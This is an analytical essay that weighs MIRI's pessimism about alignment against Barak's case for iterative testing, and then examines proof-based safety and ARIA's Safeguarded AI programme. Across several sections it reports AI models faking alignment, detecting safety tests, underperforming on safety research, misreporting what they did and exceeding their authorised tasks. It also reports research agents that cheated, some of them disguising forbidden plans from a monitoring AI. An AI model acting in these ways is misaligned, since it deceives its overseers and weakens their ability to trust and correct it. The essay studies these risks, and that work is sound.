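A small team can usually blame failure on a lack of money or computing power, but MIRI can't blame computing power for its failure to solve the diamond problem. Anyone working on that problem may assume as much computing power as they like, and still nobody has solved it. This suggests that the team lacked an idea that larger computers would not have provided. The same applies to the companies now building AI, since their enormous computing power does not by itself give them a way to give a system a chosen goal. But assuming unlimited computing power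 can also make the problem harder than the practical one, so the lack of a solution is better evidence that the problem is conceptual than that it is too hard to solve.

MIRI's uneven progress is also evidence about how hard alignment is. It did best on reasoning about unsettled mathematics and gave itself its lowest marks for work on specifying values and tolerating the designers' mistakes. Every approach to alignment has to deal with those last two problems in some form, whereas few need a theory of belief about the digits of π. Since the same team produced logical induction but not a working shutdown button, there is some reason to think that the shutdown button is the harder problem, and less reason to blame the team. The evidence would be stronger if MIRI had tried equally hard on both. It began with the mathematics that was easiest to state, so part of the pattern reflects where the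 effort went.

MIRI also seems to have lowered its target. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post recalled a deliberate change in about 2016, but wasn't sure of the date. MIRI had aimed for an AI that would act on what humanity would want on reflection. Its new aim was a limited and correctable AI that could do enough science and engineering to make the world safe for a while, after which people, probably in the form of minds copied into computers, could finish the job. A reader of *What Just Happened* put the change at around the same time. Failing at an easier task is worse news, but this one still depended on correctability, so lowering the target did not remove the hardest known obstacle.

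If MIRI is right about the rest of the field, its own failure is even stronger evidence that alignment is hard, because other researchers' apparent successes give no reason to discount it. In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or was approaching them in a way that "assumes away" those difficulties. A commenter on *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, explained the complaint by saying that people who favour gradual approaches offer concrete solutions to an abstract problem, and that if they have misunderstood the problem, the only question is where they have hidden the difficulty. On this view, researchers have learned a great deal about AI as engineering but have made no progress on the abstract problem.

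Christiano disagrees with MIRI about what its failure shows, but he partly shares this opinion of the field. He wrote that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever research is easiest. He also thought that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. And he pointed out that researchers in other fields usually pick problems that look just within reach, while people work on alignment because it matters. So there is no guarantee that alignment is solvable, and the high success rate of ordinary science is a poor guide to it.

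But MIRI's complaint also weakens the case it is meant to support. If nearly everyone else has avoided the core of the problem, they have not yet failed at it, and the record consists of one institute's attempt and a few related ones. MIRI can answer that so many capable people would not keep avoiding a problem unless it were hard to make progress on. That is fair, but people also avoid problems that are unfashionable, badly paid or difficult to explain to a funder, and alignment was all three for most of MIRI's history.

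## Must safety be known in advance, or can it be reached by testing and correction?

AI companies mostly make their systems safer the way engineers improve other products. They test a model, correct the faults they find and use the experience when they build the next one. Yudkowsky thinks this will fail for superintelligence. By 2022 he no longer asked for proof, but in *AGI Ruin* he still wanted people to have, before they relied on a very powerful AI, "justifiable cause to believe" that it would not kill everyone. About ten years earlier, in the forum dispute over rough safety methods, he had demanded the same kind of advance knowledge.

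### Why a plan that looks 40% likely might have no chance

In that dispute, two sceptics preferred a rough method with a fair chance of partial safety to a provable method that would probably never work. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that their proposers thought had a 40% chance of working but that he knew had none. He objected to the rough method partly because the risk recurs each time an AI rewrites itself. He also argued that someone content with a 40% chance will stop examining the design before finding out that it fails. He advised people to pick a small part of the problem and solve it so well that they know they have solved it, because only this kind of work builds skill.

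He did see a use for tests. Programmers could write tripwires, code that halts the AI if, for example, it starts looking for ways to deceive them. People could also watch for warning signs too vague to put into code. But if an alarm went off, he wanted the designers to abandon the whole approach. He thought it suicidal to correct the fault and declare the AI back on track, even if the people proposing this gave it an 80% chance of working. A correction may remove the warning sign without removing its cause.

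One participant argued for several layers of protection, each fallible. If an AI has a 20% chance of getting past each of three unrelated safeguards, it gets past all three less than 1% of the time. Another participant replied that an AI far cleverer than its makers would find a single weakness they had never thought of, so all the layers would fail together. The first participant objected that this credited the AI with magical powers. The calculation holds only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, and nobody in the discussion could show whether they would.

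The sceptics agreed with Yudkowsky that rough methods would be useless for an AI that improved itself explosively, but they doubted that the first general AI would do so. They hoped for a slower period in which some people kept imperfect systems under control while others finished a safer design. The claim that a 40% plan has no chance therefore holds only if the AI rewrites itself a great many times, the risk of failure does not shrink, and people have too little time to step in. Companies have since improved AI mainly by training new models, which they can test before release, so the original claim does not fit how AI is now developed.

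### Why the first critical try might fail

Yudkowsky's later argument, about the first critical try, applies even to an AI that never rewrites itself, but on its own it supports a weaker conclusion than the old argument did. A small risk repeated a billion times becomes near-certain failure, whereas having only one try doesn't change the chance that it succeeds. If a method has a 40% chance of working, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. Staking humanity on a 40% chance would be reckless, but doom would not be near-certain. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky also needs the chance of success on the first try to be very small.

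Yudkowsky thinks it is small because many problems will appear only when it is too late to experiment with them. His example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that acts better aligned than it is in order to deceive its programmers. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after it does. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on the real problems. He also expects a sudden gain in ability to bring out many of these problems at about the same time.

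Suppose, for illustration, that five problems are new at the critical moment, and that methods developed on weaker AI have a 50% chance of handling each. Their chance of handling all five is about 3%. If they have a 90% chance on each problem, their chance of handling all five is about 59%. With the same 90% chance and only one new problem, they succeed 90% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how far the critical AI differs from the last one people could safely test.

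It also requires failure to be final. The AI must be both able and inclined to defeat everyone, and nobody else can have the means to stop it.

### The case for testing

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, disputed both conditions in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* in January 2025. He did not claim that safety would take care of itself, and he expected AI to reach roughly human ability within two to four years and to become superhuman at more and more things in about the same time. But he assumed that these systems would largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, researchers can develop safety methods on today's models and expect much of what they learn to apply to stronger ones. He also doubted that a method with no sign of working now would work later.

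On this view, companies would align a long series of models, each a little stronger than the last, so nobody would have to get from a harmless AI to a superintelligence in one step. Companies would need to extend their methods only slightly each time. Barak does not expect general AI to arrive at a definite moment. He thinks people may recognise it only in retrospect, as they do with recessions.

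Barak also asks for something easier to test than love of humanity, which is compliance with a detailed written specification. Where the wording runs out, the AI should follow the specification's spirit as an ordinary person would understand it. Developers could then measure how often the AI complies, and for more dangerous uses spend more computing power to raise the figure from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to do this. He compares it to commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights but took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled about a hundredfold. He notes that AI developers do not have 50 years, and that they have no single outcome to count, whereas airlines can count safe landings.

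Barak expects safety to come from many partial safeguards rather than one brilliant solution, and he thinks developers must start building them now. He compares this to computer security, where finding a flaw in a program helps little unless its maker already has a way to send users fixes they can trust. He thinks detecting misuse matters more than refusing harmful requests, because a person looking for help with a weapon has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection every time. The same would apply to an AI with bad intentions, provided that it could not corrupt or outwit whatever was monitoring it.

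Barak disagrees most with Yudkowsky about what makes a failure final. He accepts that people would be doomed if the only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity. But he thinks the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. If aligned AIs have far more computing power than misaligned ones, a misaligned superintelligence could do massive harm without destroying humanity, and people could still learn from the failure.

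This would defeat the critical-try argument even if early attempts at alignment often failed. But most of the powerful AIs would have to be aligned to begin with, and if companies train them by similar methods, one hidden fault could affect attackers and defenders alike. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make agreements with one another that exclude humans, and thinks an AI set to check another would do the same, though nobody can test this directly yet.

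*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people need only align an AI that can replace human researchers, and that this AI would solve the remaining problems for its successors. Humans would then never have to test a superintelligence themselves. Barak doubts that this will be a separate stage, because he expects companies to be using powerful AI agents throughout the economy by the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher.

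### Tests on an AI that cannot win

The pessimists reply that a careful series of tests can succeed at every step but the last. Suppose a company builds an AI almost able to kill everyone. The company catches the AI faking good behaviour, works out why, corrects it and confirms that the correction worked. Then it trains a much stronger AI, and the correction fails for a reason that did not exist at the smaller scale.

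Yudkowsky's example of such a reason is an AI that has a real chance to kill its programmers and take control. Only an AI that expects to succeed really faces this choice. Researchers can stage a similar situation for a weaker model, but he expects that training the model to behave well in it would produce patches that fail in a superintelligence. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum reply to Barnett and colleagues' criticism of the 2025 book, adds that the best current models probably know when people are testing them, and that an AI that does not believe it could escape or take over might not try.

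This worry is reasonable, since a shopkeeper can't find out whether a clerk would steal by leaving him alone with an empty till. But pessimists cannot count every bad result as evidence for their view while dismissing every good one. By the rules of probability, if finding deception would make doom more likely, then looking properly and not finding it must make doom less likely.

Passing a safety test may lower the estimated chance of doom only slightly. Suppose a person puts that chance at 90%, and thinks a model would pass a certain test 90% of the time if doom is coming and always if it is not. A pass lowers the estimate only to 89%. If the test would catch half of the dangerous models, a pass lowers it to about 82%. So a pessimist who thinks that tests of weak models hardly ever catch the relevant fault can consistently remain pessimistic after a pass, but has to base the case on the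 theory of how training works.

How fast AI improves matters to both sides, because it determines how different the critical AI will be from the last tested one and how long people will have to study it. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 essay, a commenter estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third. There may not be that much time. *AI #193*, a November 2026 issue of Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that it may imminently meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Companies that use AI to speed up their research could build the next model before they understand the last one.

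### An AI that corrects other AIs

Some researchers at Anthropic hope that AI can speed up safety research too. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu, Jan Leike (formerly of OpenAI) and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Training a model this way is a small version of the problem people would face in supervising a superintelligence.

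*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes an experiment in which AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults, one at a time, in small public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to requests that disguise a harmful purpose. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip.

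Each attempt was scored on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues held back another test that did not count toward the score. The agents could not have the small model copy a stronger one, and they could not use a method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on the test that Chen and colleagues had held back. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always did better than no treatment when another AI invented new situations to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, its summary of the study, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model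 and a perfect score, depending on the fault. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked towards a single test. The model evidently learned too little from a narrow measure, as the pessimists would expect, but several different measures worked much better.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven faults that the researchers had worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

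The corrections may also have done more damage than the main results suggest. The check for damage could not reliably detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. Because a Claude model both invented the new situations and judged the responses, problems that Claude models tend to miss could also have gone undetected.

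The part of the study closest to the real problem used a weaker AI to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, had closed 72%. This is a strong result for so little data, but the two models were almost equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that combines many tests, so it shows little about correcting an AI far more capable than the one correcting it.

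A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' roughly 1,600 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Some copied the format of a test into their training data, and others tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewing it. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not disclose as much.

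Chen and colleagues say their method needs a fault that somebody already knows how to measure. If a fault is new or very rare, the agents have no score to improve. Other faults might appear only during days of independent work, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. The researchers also did not check whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study therefore supports Barak's view about known faults and modest increases in size, but it barely addresses Yudkowsky's worry about problems that first appear in a dangerous AI.

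### Models that get better and riskier

The companies' own safety assessments from 2026 show a similar split. *Section 4a*, a summary of the report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". The model also probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any the company had released. *Section 4a* explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often. So progress on alignment does not guarantee that overall danger is falling.

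In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The model was less capable overall than one already on sale. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's estimate that the risk was very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A LessWrong post, *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, criticized the assessment of an earlier model in detail. It praised the report's honesty but argued that some of its reassuring conclusions rested on tests that the report's own findings put in doubt. It added that none of this showed the model was unsafe.

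Even a sound test of one model may not cover the way people use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports an experiment in which teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A company that tested only single agents would miss this. Now that engineers know about the problem, they could add tests of teams, and Barak expects safety to improve through this kind of correction.

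The clearest case of a company acting on a bad result came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

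OpenAI kept the underlying model. It planned to find the cause of the faults and then train the model further, rewarding the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

In the old forum dispute, Yudkowsky objected to this sequence, in which people detect a fault, correct it and carry on. He argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. If a retrained model scores better on honesty, it may have become more honest, or its dishonesty may have become harder to detect. A test not used in the retraining would help to show which had happened, as it did for Chen and colleagues, unless the model had learned to recognise tests in general.

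There are signs that this is happening. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety* relayed a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. It gave no figures, so the report is better evidence that the trend exists than of how large it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, mentions a finding that the earlier GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That would be a serious problem for any plan to have AI align its successors, especially if the model was holding back on purpose. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions against several outside organisations during the year.

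OpenAI relies on testing, but it did not conclude from all this that testing was enough. It wrote that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Who would have predicted these results?

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits both views. The table compares what each would lead a person to expect.

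| Result | If testing and correction work | If the critical-try argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger | Expected | Possible, because all of these models are weak |
| A weaker AI corrects a slightly stronger one | Expected | Possible, because neither could defeat its makers |
| Tests find more deception in a newer model before release | Expected at times, and a reason to delay | Expected, with a risk that retraining hides it |
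| Newer models detect tests more often | Possible, but a threat to the whole method | Expected |

The successful corrections count somewhat in favour of testing. If the agents' methods had failed on the test they never saw, or on a model twice the size, the case for learning from weaker models would have been much weaker. Yudkowsky had not predicted such a failure, since he expected trained obedience to break only far outside the situations it was trained on. His view was compatible with either outcome, so the success supports it less than it supports the case for learning from weaker models.

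Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which counts against Barak's approach. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that an AI aware of its situation could deliberately behave in ways that deceive its inspectors, including about how intelligent it was. Barak's approach can still work if researchers find tests that models cannot recognise, or find reliable evidence in the models' ordinary use. Otherwise, the many good results he hopes to collect will become less informative as the models become more dangerous.

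The case of GPT-6.1 Astra does little to show which view is right. A supporter of testing can point out that the warning worked and OpenAI heeded it. A pessimist can reply that a more capable model was less honest than its predecessor, and that the company's remedy was more of the same kind of training. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't establish what would happen with an AI that could pass the tests while intending harm.

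None of the tested models was a superintelligence, so no result shows directly whether alignment would hold in an AI that could defeat its makers. Earlier generations of models can still provide evidence. Barak's assumption will become more plausible if each generation fails mainly in ways that tests of the previous one predicted, and if old corrections keep working. Yudkowsky's will become more plausible if each generation has serious faults that nobody foresaw.

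Anthropic's safety cases already depend partly on how weak its models are. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model cannot undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. This argument is legitimate for a model with those limits, but once a model is reliable enough to undermine its tests, the company will need another reason to trust the results.

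## Can proof-based safety return now that AI systems prove theorems?

A mathematical proof could give people a reason to trust an AI that can deceive its testers. In 2023 and 2024, while MIRI was turning from research to policy, other researchers took up proof again with a different aim. MIRI had wanted an AI to prove, before each change to itself, that its goals would survive the change. The newer proposals try to prove limits on what an AI can do, even if its goals are hostile.

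### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro based their plan on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. They pointed out that a complete checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore ask an untrusted AI for a proof and check it with a program they trust. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false from true axioms.

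The plan extends proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it will meet a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same rule for drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI. They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA machine and the drone would each need a proof of safety before acting, so the attack could fail at any stage.

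"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate the property, and a powerful AI may find it. But this applies only where no proof exists, and a system can be safe although nobody has found the proof, perhaps because it is too long to write down. The argument also covers only the system as its designers have described it, and an attacker can use anything they left out.

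Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because the networks' inner workings are too messy. Instead, networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code that people could verify and run. Like MIRI's 2017 programme, this plan aims for AI that people can understand, but MIRI tried to replace gradient descent, while this plan keeps it for learning and discards the network afterwards. They acknowledge that an AI might have to be as capable as a person before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They would rather have a second AI take the first one's network apart, using methods that researchers were only beginning to develop.

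### A model, a limit and a check

Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the 17 researchers who generalized the approach the following year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI's outputs are used only after the verifier has approved them.

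Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on a scale.

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Judges decide by intuition | A few limited rules, written by hand in formal language | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
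| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Unlike the goals in MIRI's theory, a specification in this scheme must be possible to satisfy completely. An AI that maximises diamonds can always make one more, so it always has a reason to take more resources. A rule such as "never exceed this dose" leaves nothing further to gain once the AI has met it. However, the AI behind the verifier may still be maximising something else and looking for harmful actions that the rule allows.

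A made-up example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI decides each hour how much painkiller a pump should give a patient, who must never have more than 50 milligrams in the body. That limit is the specification. The world model says that the pump delivers exactly what it is told to, and that the body clears at least 10% of the drug every hour before the next dose. A small program keeps a running figure for the amount in the body, starting from zero, and allows a dose only if

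0.9 × (last hour's figure) + (new dose) ≤ 50.

The proof has two steps. First, if the figure was at least as high as the true amount last hour, it still is this hour, because the body clears at least as much as the program assumes. Second, the program never lets the figure pass 50. The true amount therefore stays at or below 50 milligrams whatever requests the AI makes, even if it is hostile, and the proof doesn't require anyone to look inside the AI.

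Suppose a patient with failing kidneys clears only 5% an hour. When the program's figure reaches 50, it still allows 5 milligrams every hour, because it assumes that the body has cleared 5. At that rate, a patient who started at 50 would have about 85 milligrams in the body after a day, and the amount would keep rising towards 100. The proof is still valid, but its world model does not describe this patient. The model also does not cover a nurse who adds a tablet by hand, an AI that persuades a doctor to switch off the program, or a child for whom 50 milligrams is already too much. The proof would also hold if the AI gave no painkiller at all.

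If the designers assumed 5% clearance for everyone, the program would allow only 2.5 milligrams an hour at the limit. That would protect more patients but halve the steady dose for the rest, some of whom might be left in pain. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious models of this kind. Because nobody can predict people's behaviour accurately, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every one.

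Errors in the world model can also bring back the repeated risk that Yudkowsky wanted proof to remove. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proven policy will meet its specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in ten thousand per hour, a full year of hourly decisions is guaranteed only about a 42% chance of meeting the specification. Raising that to 99.9% would require a risk of about one in ten million per hour. These guarantees are minimums, and the true chance may be much higher. Their paper recommends monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a simple backup if they appear. The pump's designers could use regular blood tests to check for such signs.

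The Löbian obstacle does not arise here, because the checker sits outside the AI and stays the same however much the AI changes, as in the fixed check that Steinhardt had sketched. A tiling agent, by contrast, had to rely on proofs that its successor would make later. But the proof would still hold if the AI's goals were bad from the start or became bad, so safety depends on whether the specification rules out all the harm that such an AI could do.

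### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs cannot guarantee safety from the dangers people worry about most. Proofs are about symbols, he wrote, and no engineer has ever proved that a machine will behave well in the physical world. His main example was the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the design contained no errors for any permitted input, but the tool did not prove that the rover would land, or even that a transistor would not fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one estimate software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate to about 40%.

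Biology would be far harder. Dickson argued that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain had already taken up 1.4 petabytes.

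Dickson also raised a problem of trust. Even if a proof about a DNA machine is correct, a buyer cannot easily tell whether their machine matches the one it describes. It might contain a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door. People using an AI over the internet would know even less about what was running. Dickson concluded that relying on such proofs would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

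Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers do not have to verify existing machines, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He also thought that physics was more complete than Dickson claimed, and cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known theories fully describe the matter and forces of everyday life, though not places such as black holes and the early universe. Carroll's argument also answers Ben Goertzel's objection about future revisions of physics, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats.

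The reply about physics does not help much with viruses or people, though. In the discussion, one participant pointed out that engineers use approximations suited to one kind of problem rather than deriving their models from fundamental physics. They fit these approximations to experiments and build in large safety margins for what they do not understand. He thought even a highly educated person could not predict how water freezes under pressure from the basic theory alone. Another participant answered that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and can check that it doesn't matter. But he too was inclined to doubt that formal verification could do what its supporters hoped.

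Some uses don't require the complete simulation that Dickson demands. A machine that makes only DNA sequences from an approved list needs no theory of the human body, and engineers could plausibly prove that its software follows the list. Tegmark and Omohundro's more modest proposal is a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The approved list would block much useful research, and the pathogen list would let a new virus through. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious screening system that would estimate the risk of harmful use for any sequence. Dickson's objection applies fully to that system, because it would need a reliable model of how molecules cause disease.

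They had anticipated the general objection and gave three answers. First, they argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This avoids overstating safety, but the guarantee may be too weak to rely on. Second, they argued that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that testing avoids such assumptions. Third, they argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attack requires less knowledge than a guarantee of safety. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way into the house. An attacker can also correct a plan while carrying it out, but a proof made in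 advance can't be adjusted in this way.

A programmer who supported proof-carrying code explained in the same debate why this matters even for software, which interacts with other programs whose behaviour is exact. Engineers could prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, and perhaps one day that it will always do its job under attack. Proving that it will never harm anything else is much harder, because a sequence of ordinary requests might trigger a fault in a distant database, and engineers can't write a rule against a fault that hasn't been discovered.

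Omohundro then said he mainly wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which is closer to what engineers can already prove. He wanted hardware that would not leak its secret keys, and limits on how much computing power an AI could use or whether it could copy itself. Another participant suggested that an AI might still build its own equipment in a hidden place, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge". His eventual solution would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. So his plan, like MIRI's, depends on agreement among competing governments and companies.

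### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA hired David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, to direct a programme on mathematics and AI safety. Safeguarded AI grew out of his proposal that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm (Dalrymple, 2023). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

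Under the original plan, researchers would build the mathematics and software, a new non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI to use them, and other teams would apply the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The finished system would act as a gatekeeper, allowing an AI's decisions only if they came with a guarantee. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade the world to use powerful AI only in this way.

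ARIA cancelled the £18 million part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He said companies would soon produce much of what the money was meant to pay for, and that he had come to think he would probably not select any team.

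The gatekeeper was the next part to lose its central place. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The round was meant to show a safer way of offering AI than an open chat service, on the assumption that companies might keep the riskiest models off the open market. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. In a revised statement of the programme's purpose, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote in May 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

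In August 2026 ARIA also merged Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area the programme had belonged to, into *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which covers trust among people and machines more generally. ARIA wrote that the original beliefs still held, that the new area had taken over the old one's whole remit, and that the change did not affect any active funding. The merger mattered less than the earlier decisions, which had already changed what the money was for.

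By the autumn, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites more teams to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state the kinds of attack they assume, and a separate group will try to break what they build.

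There is good reason to expect useful results from this. In an earlier American military programme, software with formal proofs, including a small operating-system core called seL4, survived sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs used to take enormous human effort, which grew quickly with the size of the program, and AI may now do most of that work. But secure software removes only some of the ways a hostile AI could do harm. ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Even so, its programme now focuses on the area where Dickson's objections are weakest, because a program's behaviour is much closer to mathematics than a hospital's.

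### What theorem-proving AI changes

Machines have become much better at finding proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system could prove about 56% of the theorems in the Metamath library without help, and in 2022 a Meta system proved about 83%. During the 2024 debate, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. Readers of a manuscript with machine-checked proofs can rely on the checker rather than on the AI that wrote it.

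This largely confirms one of the predictions on which Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends. However, a checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody still has to make sure that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants code that sorts a list but requires only that no item in the output be smaller than the one before it, forgetting to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is very short. An AI that is better at finding proofs will also be better at finding programs like this one.

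A missing clause in a definition of harm is harder to spot than a missing item in a list, and could go unnoticed until an AI exploited it. Ammann writes of her own programme that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA therefore funds tools that help people examine these, for example by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows.

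AI can help with this work too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them disagree. That would have caught the empty list, and perhaps the child in the pump example. But people would still have to decide which answer was right. If they left that decision to the AI, they would be relying on its judgement about what people value, and the proof was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

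Matching the model to the real system depends even less on proof. No theorem shows that a particular patient has healthy kidneys. Better AI may build better models from the data people have, but somebody still has to take the blood sample, inspect the machine or wait to see what a drug does. Dickson expected AI at the level of a human expert to make little difference, since experts had already spent decades on such models, and he thought only a superintelligence would really help. This may be too pessimistic, because an AI can work much faster than a person and in thousands of copies, though the experiments would still take time.

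### Would the theory still come too late?

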